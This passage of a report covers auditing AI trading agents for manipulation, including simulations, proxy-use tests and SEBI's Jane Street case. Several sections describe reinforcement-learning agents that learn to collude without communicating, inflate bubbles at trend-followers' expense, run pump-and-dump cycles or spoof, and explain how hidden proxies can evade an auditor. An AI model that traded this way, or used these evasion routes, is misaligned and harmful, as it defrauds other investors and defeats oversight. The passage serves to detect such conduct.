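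An order can also be suspiciously small. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that informed agents trained by reinforcement learning can learn, without communicating, to trade less than they would under competition and so earn higher profits. In the running example, two traders with the same 40-cent signal would each buy about 13,300 shares if they competed and 10,000 if they acted as a cartel. As a cartel, they would put less of their information into the price, but neither would have any excess shares, so an auditor looking only for oversized orders would pass them both.

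### Did the timing fit?

Price impact is a cost to an informed trader, who pays more for each share as the price rises. To limit it, the trader usually splits the order, spreads it over time and trades when the market is busy. *Smooth Trading with Overconfidence and Market Power* (Kyle, Obizhaeva and Wang, 2018) models informed traders who move gradually towards the holdings they want, even though prices immediately reveal the average of everyone's signals. In the model, the price a trader gets depends on how much the trader holds and how fast that holding is changing, so trading faster costs more.

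A trader applying price pressure places the order for its impact, which must last until the linked position is valued. Suppose that position is a swap on 60,000 shares that settles on the 4 p.m. closing price. Buying 30,000 shares just before the close raises the price by 30 cents and adds $18,000 to the swap's value. If the agent bought them at 10 a.m. and half the impact faded by the close, the gain would be only $9,000. An agent that receives good news at 10 a.m. but waits until 3:55 p.m. to buy risks the news getting out first, and the information gives it no reason to wait.

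An agent can have innocent reasons to trade quickly or late. It may need to hurry because the news is likely to become public in ten minutes or because other traders may have the same signal. Many investors trade at the close because that is when the most shares change hands. The auditor should therefore compare the agent's trading on days when a linked contract settles with its trading on ordinary days. If it places 60% of its volume in the last ten minutes on settlement days but only 10% on ordinary days, the difference needs an explanation. The auditor can also replay a logged day with the settlement moved to noon and see whether the agent's buying moves with it. These checks need a known settlement time, as does the timing rule that Fox and colleagues propose.

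### Informed agents that manipulate together

All of these tests count real information in the agent's favor, but recent research on AI planning describes agents that use real information to start a bubble.

Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, presents work with Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji on a simulated market with three main groups of traders:

- Positive-feedback investors, or trend-followers, buy after the price has risen and sell after it has fallen.
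- Arbitrageurs trade against prices that have moved too far, but constraints limit how much they can do.
- A few informed speculators, whom the researchers replace with AI agents, know about changes in the asset's value.

De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990), in *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation*, showed that informed traders can profit by buying more than their news justifies, because the rising price attracts trend-followers who later buy the shares from them. This can destabilize prices, but *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing* (2012) generalizes the model and includes a case in which the informed traders stabilize them.

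The new work examines whether several informed traders can coordinate on such a scheme over time. Dou identifies two obstacles. Once the price is far above value, each speculator would do better to sell before the others, so a plan to hold and then sell together tends to break down. The researchers call this time inconsistency. It is also difficult to punish a speculator who abandons the plan early if no large bubble forms. The paper shows that coordinated bubbles can nevertheless be an equilibrium, meaning that no speculator gains by departing from the plan.

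The agents learn by a form of Q-learning, a common type of reinforcement learning. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, explains the basic version. The agent keeps a table with an entry, called a Q-value, for every combination of a market state and an action. The entry estimates how much that action will earn in the long run. After each trade, the agent blends what just happened into the old estimate:

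new Q = (1 − a) × old Q + a × (profit + ρ × best Q in the next state)

The weight a determines how quickly new experience replaces old, and ρ sets how much future profits count relative to present ones. If the old estimate was $100, the latest experience was worth $200 and a is 0.1, the new estimate is $110. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value but sometimes tries another, and does so less often as its estimates improve.

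Goldstein calls this basic version "reactive" because the agent only responds to past outcomes. The planning version, which the researchers call coupled Q-learning, adds structure so the algorithm can anticipate how the market will develop and plan for it.

When the asset's value rose, the planning agents bought aggressively at the same time and pushed the price above the new value. They then coordinated to sell their holdings, and the price fell back to the true value. They profited at the expense of the trend-followers. Neither the reactive agents nor the benchmark without collusion among speculators produced this pattern. After bad news, the planning agents used the same strategy in reverse and drove the price too low. When trend-following was strong, the planning agents settled on these strategies and made the market considerably more fragile.

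The agents coordinated through the price, though nobody had told them to cooperate and they had no way to communicate. In the researchers' earlier work on collusion, agents learned that if one traded too aggressively, the price would cross a threshold and the others would trade aggressively too, wiping out the gain. The planning agents used a more elaborate version that Dou describes as compounded price-trigger rules.

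The running example can illustrate the mechanism, though its numbers are not from the paper. Two agents both know that the share is worth $100.40. Together they gradually buy 60,000 shares at an average of $100.30, which raises the price to $100.60. Trend-followers then buy 1,000 shares for each cent of that rise, which raises the price to $101.20. The agents sell all 60,000 shares at an average of $100.90 and make $36,000. When the news comes out, the price settles at $100.40. If the agents had stopped buying at $100.40 and held their shares until the news, they would have made $8,000.

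These agents do well on most of the tests. Their signal was correct. The price rose from $100.00 to $100.60 while they were buying and ended at $100.40, so two-thirds of the impact lasted. They had no linked position, so a position swap would find nothing.

The size test can fail too, because in a market full of trend-followers, the information-only order may itself start the bubble. The auditor should therefore calculate that order as if the agent had to hold its shares until their value became public, which excludes any profit from reselling them to trend-followers. By that standard, the two agents should have stopped buying at $100.40 at the latest, and the last 20,000 shares were excess.

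If a planning agent forecasts how other traders will respond to its order, the auditor can replay the agent with that forecast response set to zero. If the order shrinks, it depended partly on drawing in other buyers. A reactive agent has no such forecast to change, so the auditor would have to retrain it in a market without trend-followers, and would then be testing a different agent from the one that traded.

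All of this evidence comes from simulations. Goldstein argues that this matters less than it would in experiments on people, because AI agents can't distinguish a laboratory from a real market. That is reasonable for the agents' behavior, but the researchers also chose the rest of the market, including how strongly the trend-followers respond and how few informed speculators there are. Real agents will also differ from one another more than copies of one algorithm. In Tran and Yu's experiments, GPT-5.5 traded almost exactly as competing traders should, so coordination is not inevitable.

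Trend-followers, at least, do exist. Pearson, Yang and Zhang (2022), in *Feedback Trading and the Chinese Put Warrants Bubble*, used investors' trading records from a large Chinese securities firm to study a bubble in the summer of 2007. A change in the tax on share trading started a rise in the price of put warrants, which are similar to put options, and investors who bought because the price was rising turned the rise into a bubble.

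AI agents may be trend-followers as well. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that language-model traders expect recent price movements to continue, much as human investors do, and that markets made up of these traders produce bubbles. Prompts that warned the models about this tendency made the bubbles much smaller. A firm could therefore use such prompts to keep its own agents from being drawn into a bubble, but an auditor certifying an informed agent has to allow for other firms that haven't done so.

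## Permitted inputs that stand in for the agent's position

Replaying an agent with a different position reveals price pressure only if the agent receives its position as an input. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), a paper about personal data, notes the same limit for any test of whether a model explicitly uses a forbidden attribute. An agent that never sees its position can still act on it through a learned proxy, meaning a permitted input or combination of inputs that moves with the position.

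Margin messages and old notes in memory can serve as proxies for the position, and so can the clock if the firm takes on linked positions at regular times. The agent's recent fills (completed trades) can also reveal the position when added together. Suppose another desk at the firm takes a linked position equal to the total of the agent's last ten fills. If the fills are independent and similar in size, each one explains only about 10% of the variation in the position, but their sum equals it. An auditor who checked the inputs one at a time might dismiss all ten fills.

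### When the clock gives the position away

Suppose a fund always holds a linked position of 60,000 shares in the last ten minutes of the days when its contracts expire, and none at other times. The agent sees the signal and the clock but not the position. If it learns from the fund's total profit, it can arrive at this rule:

order = 50,000 × s, plus 30,000 in the last ten minutes of an expiry day

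When the signal is 40 cents in those minutes, the agent buys 50,000 shares. With an ordinary time of day as the baseline, SHAP attributes 20,000 of those shares to the signal and 30,000 to the time of day. It attributes none to the agent's position because the position isn't an input.

A high ranking for time of day among an agent's inputs is not by itself cause for alarm. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, time of day was among the top three inputs for every type of trader, including the rational arbitrageur. The researchers think this reflects the market's daily cycle, since the average hourly price move was 1.6 to 1.7 times as large at the busiest time of day as at the quietest.

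The auditor can check whether the time and date only change the size of the agent's trades or also make it buy without a signal. If the market is twice as deep near the close, an honest agent doubles its orders in both directions, buying 40,000 shares on a 40-cent signal and selling 40,000 on the opposite signal, and it doesn't trade when there is no signal. The fund's agent buys 30,000 shares with no signal, but only in the last minutes of expiry days.

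The fund could reply that the clock is a signal because prices tend to rise in those minutes. Withholding some of the orders at random would test this. If the fund is right, prices should still rise when the agent doesn't buy.

### When the signal gives the position away

The second case is harder. A fund that trusts its signal may buy swaps on the strength of it as well as shares. Suppose it sizes its linked position by the rule L = 150,000 × s, so a 40-cent signal comes with a linked position of 60,000 shares. The best order is then

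50,000 × s + 0.5 × (150,000 × s) = 125,000 × s

An agent that sees only the signal can learn this rule. It buys 50,000 shares on a 40-cent signal. Every attribution method credits all 50,000 to information, though 30,000 of them are price pressure. The table compares the rules.

| Signal | Information-only order | Clock as proxy, end of an expiry day | Signal as proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +$0.40 | buy 20,000 | buy 50,000 | buy 50,000 |
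| None | no trade | buy 30,000 | no trade |
| −$0.40 | sell 20,000 | buy 10,000 | sell 50,000 |

In the last column, the agent buys only on good news and sells only on bad news. Its signal predicts value, and it doesn't trade without one. Comparing days with and without a linked position doesn't help either. If the fund stopped buying swaps for a week, the agent would keep trading 125,000 × s, because it receives no information that the swaps are gone.

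The size of the agent's orders shows that it is not trading on information alone. On average, it loses money on the shares, while its buying adds $30,000 to the value of the linked position, compared with $12,000 for the information-only order. But this inference depends on the price impact the auditor assumes, and an agent with a smaller linked position may not overpay for the shares.

### How the training reward builds the position in

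Both rules follow from one calculation. An agent that can't see L can still maximize the firm's expected profit given what it does see. Its best order is the earlier formula with L replaced by E[L | inputs], the average linked position that goes with a particular set of inputs:

x = s/(2λ) + E[L | inputs]/2

So the agent adds half of the position its inputs predict. In the first case, the clock predicts 60,000 shares at the end of expiry days and zero otherwise. In the second, the signal predicts 150,000 × s. An imperfect proxy produces proportionally less pressure. Suppose the position is equally likely to be 60,000 shares long or short, and a margin message gives the correct side 75% of the time. A message indicating a long position then predicts 30,000 shares long on average, so the agent buys 15,000 extra.

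The agent doesn't have to work any of this out while trading. During training, larger purchases on good news earned more because they raised the value of the swaps, so the agent learned to respond more strongly to good news. Once the agent is live, the log contains only a genuine signal. An audit that starts with the first live order therefore misses the training stage, when the position affected how the agent learned to trade.

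The term containing L comes from the reward. An agent rewarded only for what its shares turn out to be worth, minus what it paid for them, would learn the rule 50,000 × s in both cases. But the firm can reintroduce the linked position's influence when it chooses which agent to use. If it trains 20 versions on share profits alone and keeps the one that made the most money for the firm as a whole, it will likely keep a version that happens to buy too much on good news.

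### What trading agents have learned from their rewards

Two papers from July 2026 describe agents that learned manipulative strategies in simulated markets where their own trades moved the price.

Tsaknaki and colleagues trained an agent that saw only its own holdings, the time step and the price, so it had no information about value. Each session had 21 steps, and the agent had to finish without any shares. At first it alternated between buying and selling. After 500 training sessions, it bought for 20 steps and sold everything in the last one. In this market, a single large sale lowers the price by much less than 20 small purchases raise it. When volatility was low or intermediate, the agent's average profit was a little over a third of what a simple pump-and-dump strategy earned with full knowledge of the market.

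At each step, the reward was the market value of the shares the agent bought, minus a cost that grew with the square of the order size. When the researchers reversed the sign of the market-value term, the agent sold first and bought back at the end. Impact in this market is symmetric, so either direction could be profitable, and the reward determined which one the agent learned. The reward also differed from the profit on the whole session. An agent rewarded for buying will buy whether or not it has discovered anything about price impact, so the profits are weaker evidence of discovery than they seem.

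In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) put one large institutional agent in a market with 20,000 small investors, most of whom followed recent price moves. The agent had seven inputs: the five-day return, its holdings, its profit, the gap between price and fundamental value, volatility, trading volume and a day counter. Its reward was its portfolio return after 2,000 trading days, with unsold shares valued at the market price. The researchers trained it by evolutionary search, which tries many versions of a network and generates new ones similar to those that did best.

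The agent learned a cycle of about 222 days. It bought for 26 days, pushed the price up for 38 days by buying and selling at the same time, sold gradually over 130 days, and then waited 28 days for the price to recover. It went through the cycle 8 to 11 times and earned an average return of 38%, while buying and holding lost 33%. The agent learned a similar strategy without the bonus for completing cycles mentioned in an appendix.

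The market's design contributed to the result. The simulation let the agent trade with itself and assumed that this raised the price, but the cycles survived when Zhou and colleagues removed that effect. Price impact also grew with the square root of order size. When they made impact linear in a simplified mathematical model of the market, the self-sustaining cycle disappeared. That fits Huberman and Stanzl's result that a trader can't profit just by buying and selling shares when price impact is linear and constant.

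Neither agent had a linked position, and both could see their own holdings, so neither paper tests a learned proxy directly. But in Zhou and colleagues' market, a smaller network with no memory needed only its holdings, the price relative to fundamental value and the day counter to learn the same cycle. An auditor would expect to find all of these inputs in a log.

Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, studied a case closer to the running example. Their manipulator, like the agent in the experiments Rauterberg describes, did worse in the market but gained on an outside holding. A reward that counted only the trading would therefore have discouraged the strategy.

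In older work, researchers often supplied the manipulative strategies themselves. In *Learning Unfair Trading*, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) gave a simulated trader a list of honest actions and a list of spoofing actions, then calculated which were best. Without fines, spoofing was among the best actions in most situations. When the researchers made spoofing costly enough, only honest actions were best. A few years later, agents were finding such strategies themselves. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* cites a 2022 study by Byrd in which an agent trained to maximize profit inadvertently discovered spoofing.

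### Defining proxy use

The most developed definition of a learned proxy comes from research on privacy and discrimination. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, start from the example of a shop that infers from purchases which customers are pregnant and sends them advertisements. In their definition, a program makes proxy use of a forbidden variable if some intermediate calculation within it meets two conditions:

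- association: the result of the calculation is closely associated with the forbidden variable
- influence: changing that result changes the program's output

The stand-in and the agent's position must each predict the other. In the clock example, the full date and time predict the position, but not the other way around. The answer to "is this the last ten minutes of an expiry day?" predicts the position and can be predicted from it, so the definition covers that calculation but not the rest of the clock's information.

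Looking inside the program matters because a firm can disguise the output. In one of the paper's examples, the shop also sends baby advertisements to customers who aren't pregnant and never read advertisements. Receiving one is then unrelated to pregnancy, though the shop still uses its inference about who is pregnant to decide who gets one.

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, adapt the definition to rules that add up weighted inputs, like those in this example. Association is the squared correlation between part of the rule and the forbidden variable. Influence is the variance of that part divided by the variance of the whole output. They recommend against setting either threshold much above 0.05.

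Whether the clock's influence exceeds that threshold can depend on which orders the auditor samples. With one expiry day a month, the last ten minutes of expiry days make up about 0.12% of trading time. Over a year of orders spread evenly through the day, the influence of the extra 30,000 shares is 0.0004, and the auditor would find nothing. In a sample where half the orders come from those minutes and half from ordinary ones, the influence is 0.08. The auditor should therefore sample heavily from the times when a linked position would pay off.

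The method also finds proxies that no single input would reveal. Yeom and colleagues trained a model to predict violent crime in 1,994 US communities from 90 inputs, none of which directly measured race. The input most closely associated with race had an association of 0.73, while a combination of 58 inputs reached 0.85 and had substantial influence on the predictions. The search took less than a second.

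In the second case, though, the definition can't distinguish the manipulative rule, 125,000 × s, from the honest rule, 50,000 × s, because they differ only in how strongly they respond to the signal. Since L = 150,000 × s, the signal is a perfect proxy for the position, and it influences every order under both rules, so the definition flags both. Yeom and colleagues allow the user to exempt one input whose use is justified. The signal would be the obvious choice, but exempting it makes both rules pass.

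Datta and colleagues have a "normative judgment oracle", in practice a person, decide whether each proxy use is acceptable. For a trading agent, that person would have to compare the order's size with that of the information-only order, which reopens the dispute over price impact.

Datta and colleagues also assume that whoever runs the program gives accurate information and doesn't try to evade detection, but a firm under investigation may have reason to mislead the auditor and try to evade detection. They tested their method on decision trees, random forests and linear models. A large neural network contains far more intermediate calculations, and a proxy may be spread over many of them.

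### Trying to predict the position

A simpler test needs only the input log and the firm's position records. The auditor trains a separate model to predict the linked position from the agent's permitted inputs, then checks the model's accuracy on days left out of its training data. The formula for the best order then shows how many shares the agent could gain from adding. Suppose the position is 60,000 shares, long or short with equal probability, and the best prediction gets the side right 51% of the time. The expected position given that prediction is only 1,200 shares, and using it would change the agent's best order by only 600.

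This limit is only as good as the auditor's model, since the agent may find a pattern that the auditor missed. Trading agents can be good at finding such patterns. The simulated traders in *Deep Learning to Trade* could profit by inferring hidden demand from prices, and their behavior broadly resembled that of a trader who knew exactly how the market worked.

Successfully predicting the agent's position from its permitted inputs shows only that the agent could have inferred it. As Datta and colleagues point out, almost anything becomes predictable with enough inputs, so forbidding inputs that predict the position would rule out most trained agents. The test also misses a position that never changes, because there is no variation to predict.

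An auditor with access to the agent's network can instead look for the position in its internal activity. Zhou and colleagues recorded the eight numbers that their agent's network carried from one day to the next. One combination of them accounted for 86% of the variation and separated the buying phase from the selling phase. The auditor could look for a similar pattern that tracks the linked position, then alter it during a replay and see whether the agent's order changes.

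This comes closer to testing use, but a clean result proves little. The smaller network carried no information from one day to the next and still followed the cycle. In the second case, any agent that represents the signal also represents the position, so changing one changes the other.

### Retraining without the linked position

The most direct way to test what training did is to retrain the agent with the linked position removed from the reward and everything else the same. The auditor then gives both agents the same inputs and compares their orders. In the clock case, the retrained agent should no longer buy 30,000 extra shares at the end of expiry days. In the signal case, its response should fall from 125,000 to 50,000 shares per dollar of signal. The test also works if the position never changes.

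Training is partly random, so the auditor has to distinguish the difference from the variation between runs. If the response to the signal varies by about 10,000 shares per dollar from one run to the next, one run of each kind would probably reveal a difference of 75,000. But if the fund's rule were L = 10,000 × s, the difference would be only 5,000, and the auditor would need about 63 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That many runs may be feasible for a small network, but hardly for a large language model, where the auditor could realistically repeat only the final stage of training on trading data.

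The auditor also needs the firm's original data, reward and simulator, and each can hide part of the problem. If the simulator understates price impact, both agents will trade too much and comparing them will not reveal it. Historical prices may contain the effects of the firm's own past buying. An agent trained on them could learn that prices rise at the end of expiry days and buy shortly beforehand, even if its reward includes no linked position.

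### Does it help to hide the position?

Hiding linked positions from the agent has some value because it makes the agent a poor tool for opportunistic manipulation. The agent can't respond to an unusual position, such as a large swap that the firm bought this morning, unless another input reveals it. If the firm's position is the reverse of its usual one, the agent's learned habit pushes the price the wrong way and costs the firm money.

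An agent that can't see its own shares can't control its inventory, and one that can't see the firm's other exposures may add to a risk that the firm is trying to reduce. A firm could show the agent its shares but hide its swaps, and have a separate risk system block orders that are too large. But the agent would then learn something about the swaps from the blocked orders.

Hiding the linked position also doesn't remove the incentive if the reward still depends on that position. The incentive instead affects how the agent responds to the clock or the signal, which a position swap can't detect. An agent that sees its linked position doesn't need a proxy, because the position is a better guide than anything that predicts it. The incentive should then affect trading only through the position input, and a position swap would reveal it. The exception is a position that follows the signal exactly,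 since the agent could learn to respond to either one.

Changing the reward is the more effective remedy. The firm can exclude linked positions from the reward and value the agent's shares at what they prove to be worth once the information is public. Using the current market price would reward the agent for pushing up the value of shares it already holds, as in Zhou and colleagues' simulation. If the firm needs the agent to consider its total exposure, it can assign linked positions at random during training, in both directions and independently of every other input. The agent then can't infer the position from the clock or the signal, so it has no reason to use them as proxies. It would still learn to push the price in response to the position itself, so the firm would have to penalize that in the reward and use position swaps to check that the penalty worked.

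## Trades that benefit positions held elsewhere

An auditor can run a position swap only after identifying the linked position. That position may belong to another desk, another company in the same group or the firm's owner, and it may not appear in the agent's input log, so the auditor has to look beyond the agent to find it.

### Trigger, nexus and target

Ledgerwood and Carpenter offer a way to organize the search. They divide a manipulation into three parts:

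- the trigger, a "price-making" trade, meaning one that helps to set a price
- the target, a linked position, which they call "price-taking"
- the nexus, the price that links the two

In the basic case, a trader intentionally loses money on one position, the trigger, to gain more on another, the target. For example, in 2006 Brian Hunter, a trader at the hedge fund Amaranth, bought natural gas futures and then sold them at a loss during the 30 minutes in which the exchange set the settlement price. Amaranth also held swaps on other exchanges that gained when that price fell. Someone who looked only at the futures would have seen the losses but not the swaps that benefited from them.

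In the running example, the trigger is the purchase of 50,000 shares, the nexus is the share price, and the target is the linked position equal to 60,000 shares. The table compares that purchase with the information-only order and an even larger purchase.

| Shares bought | Profit on the shares | Gain on the linked position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $4,000 | $12,000 | $16,000 |
| 50,000 | −$5,000 | $30,000 | $25,000 |
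| 80,000 | −$32,000 | $48,000 | $16,000 |

The linked position gains $12,000 even when the agent trades only on its information, so a gain there doesn't by itself prove that the agent traded to benefit that position. Buying 50,000 shares instead of 20,000 costs the firm $9,000 on the shares but adds $18,000 to the linked position.

Ledgerwood and Carpenter measure the loss against the trader's best alternative instead of against zero. The difference matters when the linked position is smaller. If it is 30,000 shares, the agent makes $1,750 on the 35,000 shares it buys, so its accounts show no loss. But it could have made $4,000, so by their measure it lost $2,250. To prove such a loss, an outsider has to show that the trader knew about the better trade and chose not to make it, which is much easier with an input log that contains the signal.

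The measure misses some cases because a seller with market power can raise a price and make money on the trade itself. The electricity company KeySpan held a swap that gave it a stake in high prices, but its bids were neither fraudulent nor uneconomic. In 2008 staff at the US energy regulator recommended closing an investigation of the company. The Justice Department then pursued KeySpan under antitrust law, and the company paid $12 million.

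In the running example's market, price pressure adds λL²/4 to the firm's expected profit when the firm has a linked position equal to L shares. That is $9,000 for 60,000 shares but $90 for 6,000. The auditor can therefore concentrate on large positions, after checking that the small ones don't add up to a large one.

### Mapping the exposures

To find possible targets, the auditor lists every position that gains or loses when the traded price moves. The list has to cover each company in the group, each desk, each AI agent, and the people who own the firm or earn bonuses from its profits. The auditor then converts each position into the number of shares that would gain or lose the same amount, which traders call its delta. For the running example, the list might look like this:

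| Holder | Position | Equivalent in shares |
|---|---|---|
| Options desk | Options to buy 100,000 shares, which gain half a cent per share for each 1-cent rise | +50,000 |
| Affiliate in Singapore | Cash-settled swap | +40,000 |
| Index desk | Short index futures that include the share | −20,000 |
| Second AI agent | Short sale | −10,000 |
| Total | | +60,000 |

The auditor compares the firm's total linked position with the amount traded. Each extra cent on the price adds $500 to the cost of buying 50,000 shares but $600 to the value of the linked position, so the firm has a reason to want a higher price even while its agent is buying.

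The auditor can also check the list against the size of the order. The best order adds half of the linked position, so an excess of 30,000 shares fits a total of 60,000. If the auditor had missed the Singapore swap, the list would total 20,000 and explain an excess of only 10,000. The other 20,000 shares would suggest that the list was incomplete.

Positions cancel out only if the same people receive the gains and bear the losses. Suppose the firm's own account holds a long swap on 60,000 shares, and a client fund the firm manages is short 60,000 shares. The net position is zero, but a higher price still makes the firm money and loses money for its clients.

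The auditor should also total the positions separately for each settlement time. A price rise that fades overnight helps a swap that settles at today's close but not one that settles next month.

Delta can badly understate how much a position gains from a price change if its payoff jumps. A contract that pays $50,000 if the share price reaches $100.50, and nothing otherwise, may gain very little from a 1-cent rise at $100.00. But buying 50,000 shares raises the price to $100.50 on average and loses only $5,000. For such contracts, the auditor should record the trigger price and the payment.

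The auditor depends on the firm for most of this information. Ledgerwood and Carpenter note that derivatives bought outside an exchange may be impossible to observe, and that some benefits, such as a better reputation, are hard to quantify. An owner could hold the swap in a personal account. In the *Mulheren* case, the shares that gained belonged to other people. A regulator can demand records from brokers and exchanges, but an auditor hired by the firm usually can't. The certificate should therefore list the companies and people it covers.

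### Jane Street's trades in India

Jane Street is an American firm that trades with its own money. On July 3, 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused four of its companies of manipulating stock indices. The National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) reproduces the 105-page interim order. In it, SEBI compares trades with linked positions much as an auditor would, though it doesn't allege that an AI agent was involved.

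Its main example is January 17, 2024. Trading in the shares and futures of the 12 banks in the Bank Nifty index was allegedly used to benefit positions in index options that expired that day. After adjusting for how much the options' prices move with the index, SEBI calculated that trading in Bank Nifty options was 353 times as large as trading in the shares. A trader could therefore move the index by trading in a small market and profit in a much larger one.

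The index opened at 46,574, down from 48,125 the day before, a fall that press reports blamed on HDFC Bank's results. SEBI divides the day into two parts:

- From 9:15 to 11:47, Jane Street bought 43.7 billion rupees' worth of bank shares and futures, and accounted for 15% to 25% of all trading in most of them. It also sold call options (rights to buy) and bought put options on the index, both of which gain when the index falls. These trades added 321 billion rupees of exposure to a fall, 7.3 times the value of its purchases.
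- From 11:49 to the close at 15:30, it sold 53.7 billion rupees' worth of shares and futures. The index closed at 46,064.

Jane Street lost 0.6 billion rupees on that day's trading in shares and futures and made 7.3 billion on Bank Nifty options. According to SEBI, the morning purchases held the index up, which let the firm sell calls at inflated prices and buy puts cheaply. The afternoon sales then pushed the index down.

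SEBI found this pattern on 15 days. On three other days, the firm traded heavily only towards the close. On July 10, 2024, for example, it sold 28 billion rupees' worth of shares and futures in the last hour and ended the day with options equivalent to a 442 billion rupee bet on a fall. SEBI reports similar trading on three days in May 2025, after the exchange had cautioned the firm in February.

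SEBI also gives the firm's results on the exchange from January 2023 to March 2025.

| Segment | Profit or loss, in billions of rupees |
|---|---|
| Index options | +432.9 |
| Stock options | +9.0 |
| Stock futures | −72.1 |
| Index futures | −1.9 |
| Shares | −2.9 |
| Total | +365.0 |

Different Jane Street companies held different parts of the trade. Indian rules bar foreign portfolio investors from buying and selling the same shares within a day, so the group's Indian company did the same-day share trading. It took nearly all the losses on shares, while the companies in Singapore and Hong Kong made about 90% of the profit on index options. An auditor who examined only the Indian company would have missed most of the profit on options.

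SEBI ordered the companies to deposit 48.4 billion rupees, which was their options profit on the 21 days, and barred them from trading until they did. It refused to subtract the losses on shares and futures because it regarded them as the cost of the scheme.

The way SEBI chose its days weakens the evidence from profits. It found 17 of the first 18 days by starting with the firm's 30 most profitable days in Bank Nifty options. Such a sample will contain mostly days when the market moved in the firm's favor, whatever the reason. SEBI says its findings are based on the pattern of trading, not the size of the profits.

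### Jane Street's reply

Jane Street called its trading "basic index arbitrage" in a letter to staff, the newspaper *Business Standard* reported (Tiwari and Modak, 2025). Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. Selling a call and buying a put at the same strike price (the price at which the holder may buy or sell) amounts to selling the index. The two option prices therefore imply a price for the index. According to *More than arb*, in the trade publication Risk.net, the implied price was more than 500 points above the price of the underlying shares when the market opened on January 17.

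Option prices in SEBI's own order support this. At the end of the first minute, a call with a strike price of 47,000 cost 479.90 rupees and the matching put cost 144.90, which implies an index of 47,335. The actual index was 46,814, which is 521 points lower. Seven minutes later the gap was about 10 points, mostly because the index had risen. In an opinion piece for the newspaper *Mint*, Mukherjee argues that the firm did what textbooks recommend.

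The price gap was a real signal, but it explains only part of the trading. An arbitrageur who bought 43.7 billion rupees of shares and futures would sell about the same amount of the index through options. Jane Street sold more than seven times as much. The gap was about 1.1% of the index, so matched trades of 43.7 billion rupees would have earned roughly 0.5 billion even if the firm had made them all at that gap. It actually made 6.7 billion after its losses on shares and futures. Most of the rest presumably came from the fall in the index. A source quoted in *More than arb* says the firm was running parallel strategies, and betting on a fall alongside an arbitrage is not in itself illegal.

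The losses on shares and futures are weaker evidence than SEBI suggests. Someone who buys a share at $100 and sells the same exposure through options at $101 makes $1 whatever happens next. If the share falls to $98, that profit consists of a $2 loss on the share and a $3 gain on the options. The auditor has to look at both sides of a trade to judge whether it was uneconomic.

Jane Street also told staff that SEBI's measure of price impact seemed disconnected from how markets work, according to the broker Upstox. The objection looks right. SEBI compared the price of each trade with the price of the trade before it and added up the differences. By this measure, Jane Street's morning share purchases raised the index by 49,048 points, more than the index's entire value, while everyone else's trades lowered it by 49,194.

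Suppose the running example's share has a bid of $99.99 and an offer of $100.01. One trader buys at the offer, another sells at the bid, and they repeat this 1,000 times. SEBI's method attributes a price rise of about $20 to the buyer and an equal fall to the seller, although neither quote has moved. The measure shows that Jane Street was willing to pay the offer price, but not how far its trades moved the index.

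The firm says earlier reviews cleared it. Tiwari reports in *Jane Street files appeal in SAT, says Sebi probe 'biased, pre-determined'* that the firm's appeal cites a study by SEBI's surveillance department. In over 90% of the periods examined, the department reportedly could not establish that the firm's trading had moved prices in ways that benefited its derivatives positions. The firm says the exchange's November 2024 review also found no evidence of this, according to Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case*. The two reviews covered 16 and 17 of the 27 months that SEBI later examined.

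Jane Street's lawyer told the Securities Appellate Tribunal in October 2026 that stocks in the index had risen when the firm sold, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). This alone proves little, because the stocks might have risen further without the sales.

SEBI lifted the ban in July 2025 after the firm deposited the money, but the firm had not resumed trading in India by October 2026. The hearings that month concerned only whether SEBI must hand over more documents. The tribunal reserved its decision on that question on October 21 (Tiwari, 2026, *Jane Street appeal*). It has not decided whether the firm manipulated the index.

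### What an input log would have settled

The documents in dispute include order logs with the time, price and quantity of each trade and the identity of the other party. They would show more of what Jane Street did, but not why. Tiwari reports in *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* that SEBI's lawyer told the tribunal the firm should explain the reasons for its trades instead of asking for more documents. An input log could support such an explanation, and only the firm could have kept one.

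The log would record the price gap at the time of each morning purchase. If a replay with no gap produced no purchases, arbitrage would explain why the firm was buying. The firm bought 5.7 billion rupees' worth of the six largest banks' shares and futures in the first eight minutes, when the initial gap closed. Most of its 43.7 billion in purchases came later, so new gaps or some other signal would have to explain them.

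The afternoon sales are harder to judge, because an arbitrageur who holds shares against expiring options has to sell the shares around the time the options expire or bear the risk of keeping them. The sign check would not settle the case. It would pass the morning purchases as hedging and flag the afternoon sales as possible price pressure, since the firm was selling while its options gained from a fall.

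The firm sold 10 billion rupees more in the afternoon than it had bought in the morning, so closing out the morning's purchases doesn't account for all of the sales. The auditor could test the rest with a position swap, replaying the afternoon with only as many options as the arbitrage needed. If the sales shrank, the additional options had influenced them.

The log might also contain a reason to expect a fall, such as an analysis of HDFC Bank's results. That would justify the options bet, but the morning purchases would still need a separate reason.

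An auditor who reviewed each agent's log separately could find nothing wrong in any of them. One agent might buy bank shares because of the price gap while another bought puts because it expected a fall. Each would be acting on a real signal, and neither would need to know about the other's position. But a manager who could see both positions might raise the first agent's trading limit because its purchases made the second agent's puts cheaper. The auditor would therefore have to examine the manager's decisions and certify the two agents together.

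### Belief, purpose and hedging in court

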